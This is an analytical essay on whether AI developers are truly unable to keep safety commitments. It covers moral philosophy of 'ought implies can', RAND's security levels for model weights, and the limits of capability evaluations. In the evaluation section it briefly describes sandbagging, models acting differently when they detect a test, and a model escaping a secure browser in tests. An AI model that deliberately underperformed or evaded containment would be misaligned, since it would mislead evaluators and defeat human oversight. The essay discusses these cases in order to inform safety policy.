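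Other actualists are more lenient: Holly Goldman, who devised the original version of the case, and Jordan Howard Sobel both hold that Procrastinate's only duty is to decline. Critics object that this lets people avoid obligations merely by having a bad character. Goldman came to think that, for moral purposes, a person is able to do something later only if wanting now to do it would lead them to do it. By that standard, directors who sincerely want to pause next year, but will give in to commercial pressure when the time comes, are unable now to pause next year.

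Even so, they may be able to do something about it today. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Actualism requires him to read, whereas possibilism lets him play video games instead, because he could still give the money tomorrow, even though he won't. Directors who doubt their own resolve are in Andy's position if they can act now to make the later pause happen, for example by giving an outside body the power to halt a training run. Actualism, which seemed to favour the company, would then require them to do so.

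### Whose inability counts

So far the company has been treated as if it were a person. Silva counts a company as a collective agent, a coordinated group with more unity than a mere collection of individuals. Lawford-Smith focuses on whether the group has a way of making decisions that lets it coordinate its members. *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* argues that such groups can have the same kinds of obligation as individuals, including the obligation to keep promises.

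A company can do things that none of its staff can do alone. Suppose that a head of security says her team cannot protect a new model by March. She may be right, given her budget, her staff and a launch date that other people chose. But the board may be able to double the budget or move the launch to September, in which case the company can protect the model before releasing it, even though her team cannot do so on its own. The board also has limits, because ordering engineers to discover a better defence does not ensure that they will.

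The difference also affects whose reluctance counts as a constraint. A director who wants to pause but is outvoted cannot make the company pause, so her colleagues' opposition constrains her. The company cannot cite the same opposition as an outside obstacle, because the board's decision is the company's decision. Lawford-Smith makes a related point about emigration from North Korea. Kim Jong-un could easily lift the restrictions on leaving, while Australia can do little to take in people who are not allowed out. His unwillingness limits what Australia can do, but he remains able to lift the restrictions. Likewise, a developer may treat its rivals' refusal to pause as a fact it has to plan around, but it cannot use its own refusal as an excuse for not pausing.

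Unlike a company, "the AI industry" has no board to make decisions for it. Stephanie Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that groups which are not agents can have abilities, but that large ones, such as "humanity" or "carbon emitters", cannot have obligations. If she is right, AI developers may together be able to halt AI development even though the industry has no duty to do so. Duties would fall on particular companies and governments, each of which would have to consider what it could do to bring about a halt.

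### What investors and the law forbid

Directors often say that their investors or the law would not let them stop training a model. Investors can refuse to provide more money, and in some companies they can replace the board. These are serious threats to a company that wants to keep growing, but a company doesn't need new funds to stop training. If shareholders replaced the directors and the new board resumed training, the old directors would have been unable to maintain the pause, but the company would have been able to and chosen not to.

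Company law leaves directors more freedom than this excuse implies. American courts generally defer to directors' honest business judgements. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue, or a substantial part of its commercial lead, for its mission. If the company's own account is accurate, investors have not prevented such sacrifices so far, though they might resist a long pause much more strongly.

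The law can prevent a company from using some safeguards. For example, American law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, which intelligence agencies use to screen their own staff. A company that needed such powers would need the government's help. Contracts are less of an obstacle, because a developer can still stop supplying a model, though it may have to compensate its customers. A developer that says the law forbids it from stopping should be able to identify that law.

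### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development both "infeasible" and "undesirable". The first claim is about what people can do and the second is about what would be good, so a halt could be desirable but infeasible, or easy to arrange but a mistake. Lawford-Smith treats feasibility and desirability as independent questions, and notes that people might once have asked whether emancipating slaves was feasible.

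Two of his three reasons, the benefits of AI and the prospect of building it safely, concern whether a halt is desirable, not whether it is possible. The third, the danger of authoritarian states building AI first, is also about desirability unless we add that those states would carry on while others stopped. With that addition, it supports the claim that a worldwide halt is infeasible for any company or democratic government without help from rivals.

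That claim is plausible, because Amodei is writing about AI development at large. But it concerns other people's willingness, a soft constraint that can change. Elsewhere in the essay he calls for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China on safety, so he evidently thinks some joint slowing is achievable. A complete halt would be harder to agree on and enforce, but it differs only in degree. Lawford-Smith holds that an outcome with a low chance of success can still be worth pursuing if it would be good enough, so a halt's low chance of success would not be enough to reject it without the argument about desirability.

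The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, thinks Amodei means a pause by America or Anthropic that China does not join. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. If Amodei would still say no, as Mowshowitz presumes, he should rely on his other two objections. This is a good question because it removes the problem of unwilling rivals and leaves only the claim that a halt would be bad.

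Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that development could be safe. Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out it was wrong. Amodei's remark nevertheless implies that Anthropic is able to stop, since changing its mind about the danger would give it a motive to stop but no new ability to do so. So a halt by Anthropic alone cannot be "infeasible", and Anthropic's old promise covered only its own models.

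## Protecting model weights from the most capable states

Anthropic suggested that some safeguards might be impossible, and took its example from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. People working on AI security still use the report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Anthropic quoted the report on SL5, but the promise it dropped was for roughly SL4, so its defence depends partly on whether RAND's doubts about SL5 also apply to SL4.

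### Five kinds of attack, five levels of security

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff of leading AI companies, about how someone might steal a model's weights and how a company could prevent it. It sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Security level | Attacks it should stop | Rough upper limit of such an attack |
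|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with less money and skill but much better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, and help from a state |
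| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, and infrastructure that a state has built up over decades |

The last two classes describe types of operation, and the same state may run both. Nevo and colleagues estimate that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 standard operations a year but give top priority to only a handful. A company with SL4 security might therefore be fairly safe from a powerful state with an ordinary interest in its work, but could lose its weights to the same state if stealing them became a top priority.

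None of the levels offers certainty. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely thwart most standard operations" by leading institutions, and its definition of SL5 is more tentative still. It also points out that many attempts have a better chance of success than one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company's defences stop 95% of standard operations and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then

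1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. A company that says it "cannot" protect its weights from states may mean only that it cannot guarantee their safety, which RAND's levels do not require.

States also have methods that criminals lack. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and asked experts how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. Eight were probably infeasible for anyone below the fourth class but feasible for states. A company that is good at keeping out criminals therefore has to defend against new kinds of attack to reach SL4.

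### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 demand

RAND lists measures for each level as estimates of the minimum needed, not as a formal standard. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

To reach SL3, a company keeps its weights on a small number of dedicated machines and lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult. It reduces the number of people with access, monitors insiders for unusual behaviour, and hires skilled outsiders to try to break in. It also needs two independent layers of defence, so that attackers who get through one still face the other.

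At SL4, the company stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. It isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how quickly data can leave. A leading model's weights are so large that a low limit makes stealing them slow and easier to notice. The company also uses confidential computing, which protects data inside the processor while a program is using it. It puts preventing leaks ahead of its other goals and has four independent layers of defence. RAND warns that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3, and perhaps changes to how data centres are set up.

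At SL5, the weights have eight independent layers of defence and sit on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. The company supervises everyone who goes near the weights and protects them as strictly as a government protects top-secret material. It makes its own critical hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If a serious fault appears on the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to diagnose it, even if customers lose service.

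### "Currently not possible"

RAND believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not yet protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Several of the SL5 measures still needed development. But RAND left out any measure that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so it saw the remaining work mainly as engineering. It thought companies would probably need help from the national security community to implement every measure.

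RAND gave five years as an example of how long it might take to develop and install the critical measures. It was unsure whether anyone would do the work without being asked, and advised starting soon. It thought companies could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, such as reducing the number of people with access to weights, within about a year if they prioritized them.

The experts disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker. If so, companies could have the protection Anthropic promised for far less than it feared. Others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case SL5 may be impossible however long a company works on it. RAND's conclusion was a compromise between these views.

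RAND did not call SL4 impossible, but a company may not have been able to reach it in 2024, because confidential computing was not yet ready for large-scale use. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was the right next step, and RAND expected it to become feasible soon. The main objections to SL4 were that it would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture, and the experts differed widely over how much.

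### Progress since 2024

Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to determine their security level. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a bleaker assessment, which found that neither data centres nor AI companies were secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. Both accounts suggest that companies had a long way to go, but neither shows how much more secure they could have become if they had tried harder.

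The task force is the most direct attempt to make SL5 possible. It works with more than 50 people, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers and national security leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adapts an American government catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. The draft's 43 controls are meant to protect against states by 2028 or 2029. They concentrate on buildings, hardware and staff, because companies have to plan these years ahead.

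The SL5 Task Force (2026) wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. That would let a company prepare now and put off the most disruptive measures until it has a model that needs them. But several technical problems remain. Nobody yet knows whether AI chips with the necessary protections will be available in time. Large training runs spread over several sites may also become impractical if companies cannot secure the connections between sites and have to move data on physical media instead.

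RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 facilities for running already trained models, and concludes that they could be built now with proven technology. Some links between parts of the facility would carry data in only one direction, and mathematical proofs would check that critical components behaved as designed. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that operators cannot freely change, and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that they would not suit most customers.

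The sentence that Anthropic quoted in February 2026 is therefore out of date as a general statement about SL5. By August, RAND thought SL5 was achievable for a model that runs in isolation, but it did not claim that a company could train its next model under the same conditions, or offer it to millions of people over the internet.

The US government has begun to help, though much of its help is guidance. In July, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, and asked for comments by late September. The draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop in July included talks on the SL5 draft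 and a separate RAND standard for SL3. Standards specify what a company should build, but they don't provide staff vetting or warnings that a foreign intelligence service is trying to break in.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, wants the government to do much more as part of a national effort to reach SL5. His proposal, IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, suggests that the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency develop better tools for auditing software, because AI companies can have billions of lines of code, far too many to check by hand. It also calls for work on hardware, staff, buildings and security operations. Companies could ask the government for this kind of help now.

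Security requirements may also rise while companies are trying to meet them. IFP warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. RAND defined its security levels by the attackers they should stop, so measures that met SL4 in 2024 may not meet it a few years later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic have published work on using confidential computing, as RAND recommended, to protect models and users' data while a model is running. Anthropic's plans after the rewrite also include "moonshot R&D", which means ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic has committed to investigating these projects, but not to reaching a particular level of security by a particular date. The training delay that Amodei announced later in 2026 was a more concrete step.

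### Anthropic's record on ASL-3 security

The most distinctive measure in the ASL-3 security that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 was a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND's report had placed this measure at SL4, so Anthropic went further here than SL3 requires.

Anthropic did less about insiders, because a footnote it changed that month excluded sophisticated and state-controlled insiders from the ASL-3 standard. RAND includes insider threats in SL3, and its experts generally agreed that these threats were a significant source of risk. A company could therefore meet the revised ASL-3 standard without reaching SL3.

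The people responsible for the standard had not agreed on its aim. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing weights. He considers that aim unrealistic in the time Anthropic turned out to have. Others had in mind a lower standard that did not cover such employees, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would probably meet it even without the limits on outgoing data.

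Anthropic's official reason for the change was that a few insiders added little to the danger from biological and chemical weapons, which may be right. But if Karnofsky is right about the timetable, the company also could not have met the stricter standard in time. It could have delayed the model, but it narrowed the standard and went ahead. Something similar happened to ASL-4 on a larger scale nine months later.

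Karnofsky also questions whether protecting weights was the best use of Anthropic's effort. He thinks the promise did some good by leading the company to build up its security team, but may have drawn attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with another target for theft, the research ideas behind a model, some of which a person could pass on in a short conversation. These are reasons to doubt that weight security should come first, but they don't show that a company would be unable to provide it.

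### Karnofsky's two-year claim

Karnofsky also made the clearest statement about feasibility from inside Anthropic. In February 2026, he wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, capabilities that would probably cross the thresholds associated with state-proof security. He did not believe there was "a plausible path" to such security in that time unless Anthropic paused AI development, potentially for years, or gave security such priority that the effect would be similar, for example by releasing its models only in very limited settings.

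These exceptions are important because they limit the claim to what is impossible at full speed. Karnofsky writes that the measures needed against the best-resourced states seem incompatible, in the near term, with being "a high-velocity AI development company". He also argues that slowing down so much would be a bad idea if others carried on. That may be true, but he would not need the argument if the company were unable to slow down.

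Karnofsky says that the old promise's goals for ASL-4 were so daunting and vague that staff had two unappealing options. They could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. He contrasts this with Anthropic's defences against people who try to trick its models into helping with weapons, where the goal was ambitious but proved achievable, and the company made real progress. This is good evidence that an unrealistic deadline can motivate a company poorly, although a date for a first working version of SL4 might have been more useful than either option.

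Karnofsky's estimate deserves some weight because he worked on the policy full-time and knew the company's plans. But he had been pushing to change the policy for a year, and he doesn't say how long each measure would take. A critic who commented on his post agrees that the promise was unachievable, so people on both sides of the argument over the rewrite doubt that Anthropic could have met it on schedule. Neither he nor the critic gives separate estimates for SL4 and SL5. Karnofsky's claim covers state-backed attackers in general, and he quotes RAND's verdict on SL5 only later, when answering the harder question of whether a company could quickly make arbitrarily powerful AI safe.

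### How long would a company have to stop?

A simple calculation shows what it would take to keep a promise of this kind. Let T be the number of months until a company would reach the capability threshold at its normal speed, and S the number of months it needs to put the required security in place. If it starts both today, then

required stop = S − T, or zero if S is smaller than T.

Suppose a company is 24 months from the threshold but needs 60 months to put the security in place. These numbers are illustrative, though 24 months matches Karnofsky's horizon and 60 months matches RAND's example of five years. After 24 months, the company would have to wait another 36 before crossing the threshold. In the meantime, it could still sell its existing models and work on new ones below the threshold.

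The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Months to the threshold | Months to the security | Required stop |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60 | 36 months |
| 12 | 60 | 48 months |
| 48 | 60 | 12 months |
| 24 | 84 | 60 months |
| 24 | 36 | 12 months |
| 24 | 24 | None |

Each month of progress on security shortens the stop by a month, as does each month the threshold moves further away. Starting late lengthens it. RAND published its five-year estimate in mid-2024. If the work had begun then and gone to plan, about 40 months of it would have been left in February 2026. With the threshold still 24 months away, the company would have needed to stop for 16 months instead of 36.

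So far the example assumes that security work has no effect on research, but restricted access and slower connections would hinder researchers. If the company's research runs at a fraction r of its normal speed, it reaches the threshold after T/r months, and the stop becomes S − T/r. At three-quarters speed, the 24 months become 32 and the stop falls from 36 months to 28. At half speed, the company reaches the threshold after 48 months and stops for 12. At 40% of normal speed, it gets there after 60 months and does not have to stop.

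In all these cases, however, the company can build the more capable model in month 60, 36 months later than it would have without the promise. It has only replaced part of the stop with slower progress before it. This explains why Karnofsky could treat an extreme focus on security as having much the same effect as a pause. The measures would also continue to slow research after month 60, which the calculation leaves out.

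A stop might also speed up the security work. When research halts in month 24, the company still has 36 months of security work to do. If it doubled the pace by moving engineers and money into security, it would finish in 18 months. AI tools might help too, and Karnofsky allows that a powerful but safe model could greatly speed up such work. But no company can be sure of S in advance. If some of the measures need a government's help and the government refuses, S has no definite value and the stop has no end date. A company that promises to wait for SL5 may therefore be promising to wait indefinitely, which would be a heavy burden but still possible.

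The 60-month figure should not be applied to SL4 without further evidence, because RAND's five years referred to SL5, which is protection against the most capable attackers. If SL4 took 36 months, the stop would last 12 months. A developer that used the SL5 figure for SL4 would then make the stop look three times as long as it would be.

### Which "cannot" applies

SL5 was impossible with the technology available in 2024, at least for a company that trained models and sold access to them over the internet, and it probably also required a government's help. As of August 2026, if RAND is right, a company can build an SL5 facility to run a finished model in isolation, and the remaining obstacles are time, money and the loss of most customers. For training new models and serving the public, SL5 still seems to depend on outside help and on hardware that nobody has yet shown to be ready. A developer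 therefore has good evidence that it cannot provide SL5 for those purposes today, but much weaker evidence that nobody will be able to by 2029.

RAND described SL4 as costly and disruptive, but only one of its components was clearly immature in 2024, and the experts expected that technique to be ready soon. Companies that continue at full speed may well be unable to finish SL4 before their next models arrive. If so, SL4 is "possible only by slowing or stopping", and it would greatly reduce productivity even after the work is done. This judgement could change, because no company has publicly shown that it can reach SL4 while training leading models, and some measures may turn out to be harder than RAND thought. But a developer that believes they are harder should be able to say which measures it cannot carry out and when it expects to manage them.

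Anthropic's announcement used evidence about SL5 to support a change that also removed its promise of roughly SL4. The company could respond that it quoted RAND only to illustrate the scale of the problem. It could also argue that a model able to speed up AI research dramatically would become a top-priority target, which SL4 would not be enough to protect. The second argument is plausible, given RAND's distinction between standard and top-priority operations. However, it shows only that SL4 might be inadequate, not that a company is unable to provide it. A company with SL4 would probably still stop most standard operations by states, which are far more common than top-priority ones.

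## Tests that cannot show a capability is absent

A developer that promises stronger safeguards for dangerous models has to know which models are dangerous. Companies therefore test each new model against their capability thresholds, and they rule out an ability if the tests show with enough confidence that the model lacks it. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it could not do this for one of its models, and OpenAI reported the same in August 2026. A developer in this position may already have the safeguards but cannot tell whether they are needed, whereas a developer trying to secure model weights knows what protection it needs but struggles to build it.

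### Why one success outweighs many failures

If a model breaks into a well-protected computer system during a test, evaluators should check that the success was genuine, since the model may have seen the answer in its training data. A genuine success is enough to show that the model has the ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may have the ability without showing it.

A model may do poorly on a test because the evaluators did not draw out its full ability. Models often do better when they reason step by step before answering, or when they make several attempts and the evaluators count only the best one. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out such basic techniques, though it thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

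Results also depend on the tools a model can use. Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff to try Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research for the model's *System Card* (2025). Most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code, the program through which they used it. A model that fails with today's tools may therefore succeed with better ones built after its release.

Models may also refuse dangerous tasks that they are able to do. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" versions, which have not been trained to refuse. It also tests versions from several stages of training, and for many dangerous abilities it reports the highest score that any version achieved.

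A harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. It may deliberately do worse than it could, which evaluators call sandbagging. Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that appears when Claude Opus 4.6 treats a situation as a test, and some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. That experiment concerned the model's conduct more than its abilities, but it is a reason not to assume that models behave the same in tests as elsewhere.

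### The rule of three

Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt if the evaluators make too few attempts. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding at a task each time it tries, and that it fails n independent attempts in a row. The probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, statisticians set this probability at 5%:

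(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model fails all n independent trials of a task, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its success rate. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failures | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
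| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

After 60 failures, the model might still succeed once in every 20 attempts. That could be enough for a criminal, who can keep trying and would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Evaluators need about 3,000 failures to bring the upper bound on the success rate down to 0.1%. They can get those fairly easily from an automated programming test, but not from a trial in which scientists spend days on each attempt.

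The rule also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 60 attempts with the same badly worded prompt may provide little more evidence than one. Above all, the bound applies only to the methods the evaluators tried. If a cleverer prompt would have worked every time, 60 failures with ordinary prompts would not reveal that. So no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability under every possible method. Safety frameworks require only adequate confidence, but developers have had trouble meeting that lower standard too.

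### Tests that models outgrow

Most tests for ruling out a capability use an easier task as a stand-in for the dangerous one. Someone who cannot swim a length of a pool cannot swim the English Channel. If she can swim a length, the test gives no reason to think that she cannot swim the Channel, but it is little evidence that she can. Similarly, if a model passes the easier test, the result is no longer evidence that the model is safe, but it is little evidence that the model is dangerous.

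Anthropic allows for inconclusive results in its tests of whether a model can work through the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. It treats a score below 50% as ruling out the ability that requires ASL-3 safeguards, and a score above 80% as evidence for it. Scores in between require more investigation.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under ASL-3. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests. Some outside testers found that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution and kept the option of removing them if further tests cleared the model. It could rule this out for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which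 did not come close to the threshold. Developers can still rule out capabilities for some models, but doing so takes longer as models get nearer to a threshold.

By November 2025, Anthropic was having similar trouble with two higher thresholds. A model crosses the first, AI R&D-4, if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The second concerns help to state weapons programmes. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to several of Anthropic's warning levels and passed others.

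| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Warning level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small research projects like those of Anthropic's staff | Score above 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Making a piece of AI software run faster | 100 times faster | 252 times at best |
| Staff who thought it could replace a junior researcher | At least half | None of 18 |
| Staff members' median estimate of their own productivity | 3 times normal | 2 times normal |
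| Experts' plans for making a difficult virus, compared with plans made without the model | Score more than 2 times as high | 1.97 times |
| Critical errors in those plans, out of 18 | Fewer than 4.5 | 5.8 |

Anthropic concluded that the model had crossed neither threshold. For AI research, it relied partly on the staff survey, because the automated tests no longer gave clear results. For biological weapons, it pointed out that even one critical error would probably make a plan unworkable. But it said it had ruled out the weapons threshold less clearly than it would like, partly because it knew little about what state weapons programmes need. The same document elsewhere describes current models as "significantly far away" from that threshold, which is hard to reconcile with this uncertainty.

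### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied mainly on staff members' impressions and a survey to rule out AI R&D-4 for Claude Opus 4.6 (*System Card*, February 2026). Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700% (quoted in the newsletter *The Memo*, 2026), so the staff had very different experiences of it or measured productivity very differently.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in the survey, which had only 16 participants. The key question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as less than 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous "Unlikely" would have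 left a great deal of doubt.

At first, five of the 16 chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly said that the model fell short. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but thought that people might be more reluctant to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed ASL-4. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, called the process "flimsy" and worried about groupthink, although he did not expect the model to be dangerous.

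METR also questioned whether full automation was the right thing to rule out. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up greatly. A survey about replacing a whole researcher could miss that speed-up.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from this kind of automation was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a whole field of research. Evidence from public use is useful, but a developer cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

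### Trials in real laboratories

Written tests cannot show whether a model helps people do practical work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small trial from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic procedures in a biology laboratory, some with access to Claude and the others with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, so it had little room to help.

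Anthropic did not treat the result as strong evidence either way, but took it as a sign that practical know-how, which many experts had seen as a major barrier for amateurs, might matter less than they thought. Its written trials were more worrying. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards produced much better plans than those with only the internet.

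Anthropic helped fund a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the results of an extensive laboratory trial it had supported were still ambiguous. One reason was that such studies are slow, and developers have more powerful models by the time the studies finish.

The delay in a long trial matters more for negative results than for positive ones. If the trial shows that last year's model helps amateurs make a virus, this year's better model presumably does too. But if last year's model didn't help, this year's still might, so a long trial can seldom show that a current model is safe.

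### What OpenAI found in Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after a few days of testing it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached Critical, the top level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

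Without waiting for proof, OpenAI tightened its security and paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote, "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*).

The proof came 25 days later, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a secure web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

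OpenAI could settle the question quickly because Astra had the capability. If Astra had lacked it, another month of failed attacks would have made the company more confident but would not have settled the question in the same way.

### Two promises about testing

A developer might promise to prove that each model lacks a dangerous capability before releasing it. Existing tests may be unable to prove this for a model close to the threshold. If so, "ought implies can" removes the duty to provide the proof.

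Under Anthropic's old policy, a model needed stronger safeguards if it had reached a capability threshold, or "if we have not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one, as Anthropic put it in May 2025. The company could keep this promise without proving that a capability was absent, by applying the safeguards to every model it was unsure about, as it did with Claude Opus 4.

A hunter might similarly promise never to shoot unless he is sure that the shape in the bushes is not a person. If it is too dark to be sure, he can still hold his fire. It would be absurd for him to shoot and then plead that nobody could have seen better in that light, because he made the promise for exactly that situation.

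A developer has a duty to apply the safeguard when it cannot rule out a capability, so it cannot use that uncertainty as an excuse for not doing so. It can always treat the capability as present, whatever the tests show, because it controls how it handles its own models. It may lack the safeguard itself, but that problem is separate from testing.

If the developer had instead promised to act only once tests proved that a capability was present, inconclusive tests would leave it free to carry on. A developer that moves from Anthropic's kind of promise to this kind, citing the difficulty of testing, shifts the risk of a mistake from itself to the public. That difficulty does not justify the shift, because it is the reason for having a cautious default.

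Anthropic also found a way to avoid deciding whether its models had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. For a model that had crossed it, the company's policy required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a report arguing that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic promised to write such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so whether one of these models had crossed the threshold no longer affected what the company had to do. Its report for Claude Opus 4.6 puts the risk of sabotage by the model at "very low but not negligible".

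This solution was sensible, but it was also easy to adopt. The threshold for help to state weapons programmes was harder to handle this way, because Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4 security, which the company did not have. Anthropic decided that it had ruled out this capability, even though it was less sure than it wanted to be. The decision may well have been right, given the errors in the experts' plans. But a score of 1.97 against a warning level of 2 is not obviously "sufficiently far below" the threshold. A cautious default protects the public only if the developer says in advance how much evidence it needs to set the default aside. Otherwise a developer that lacks the safeguard, and has commercial reasons to release the model, can accept weaker evidence.

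### The zone of ambiguity

A serious objection to this kind of default is that it will apply to almost every new model if developers can hardly ever rule out a capability. People will then learn very little from knowing that it applies.

A calculation with invented numbers makes the point. Suppose that one new model in ten really has a dangerous capability, and that the tests never wrongly clear a model that has it. If they also fail to clear 20% of the harmless models, then the probability that an uncleared model is dangerous is

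0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 36%.

That is much higher than the original 10%, so governments and other companies would have reason to take notice. But if the tests fail to clear 95% of the harmless models, the figure is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%.

An announcement that the developer "cannot rule out" the capability would then be almost worthless as a warning.

Anthropic says its own policy ran into a similar problem. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Instead it found itself in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where a model is clearly close to a threshold but nobody can say whether it has crossed it. The company took precautions with its own models, but because it was uncertain, it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

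Precautions also burden developers and users, even if the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring of models in training and testing added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run them.

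The objection is right about the default's value as a warning, but a safeguard also protects people, even if its use reveals nothing about what a model can do. If the default applies to every new model, the developer has in effect promised to apply the safeguard to all its leading models, and it might as well say so. That would be a reasonable policy for classifiers or monitoring. For a safeguard as demanding as ASL-4 security, it would be very expensive, and a developer might reasonably object to the cost.

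### Making uncertain evidence more useful

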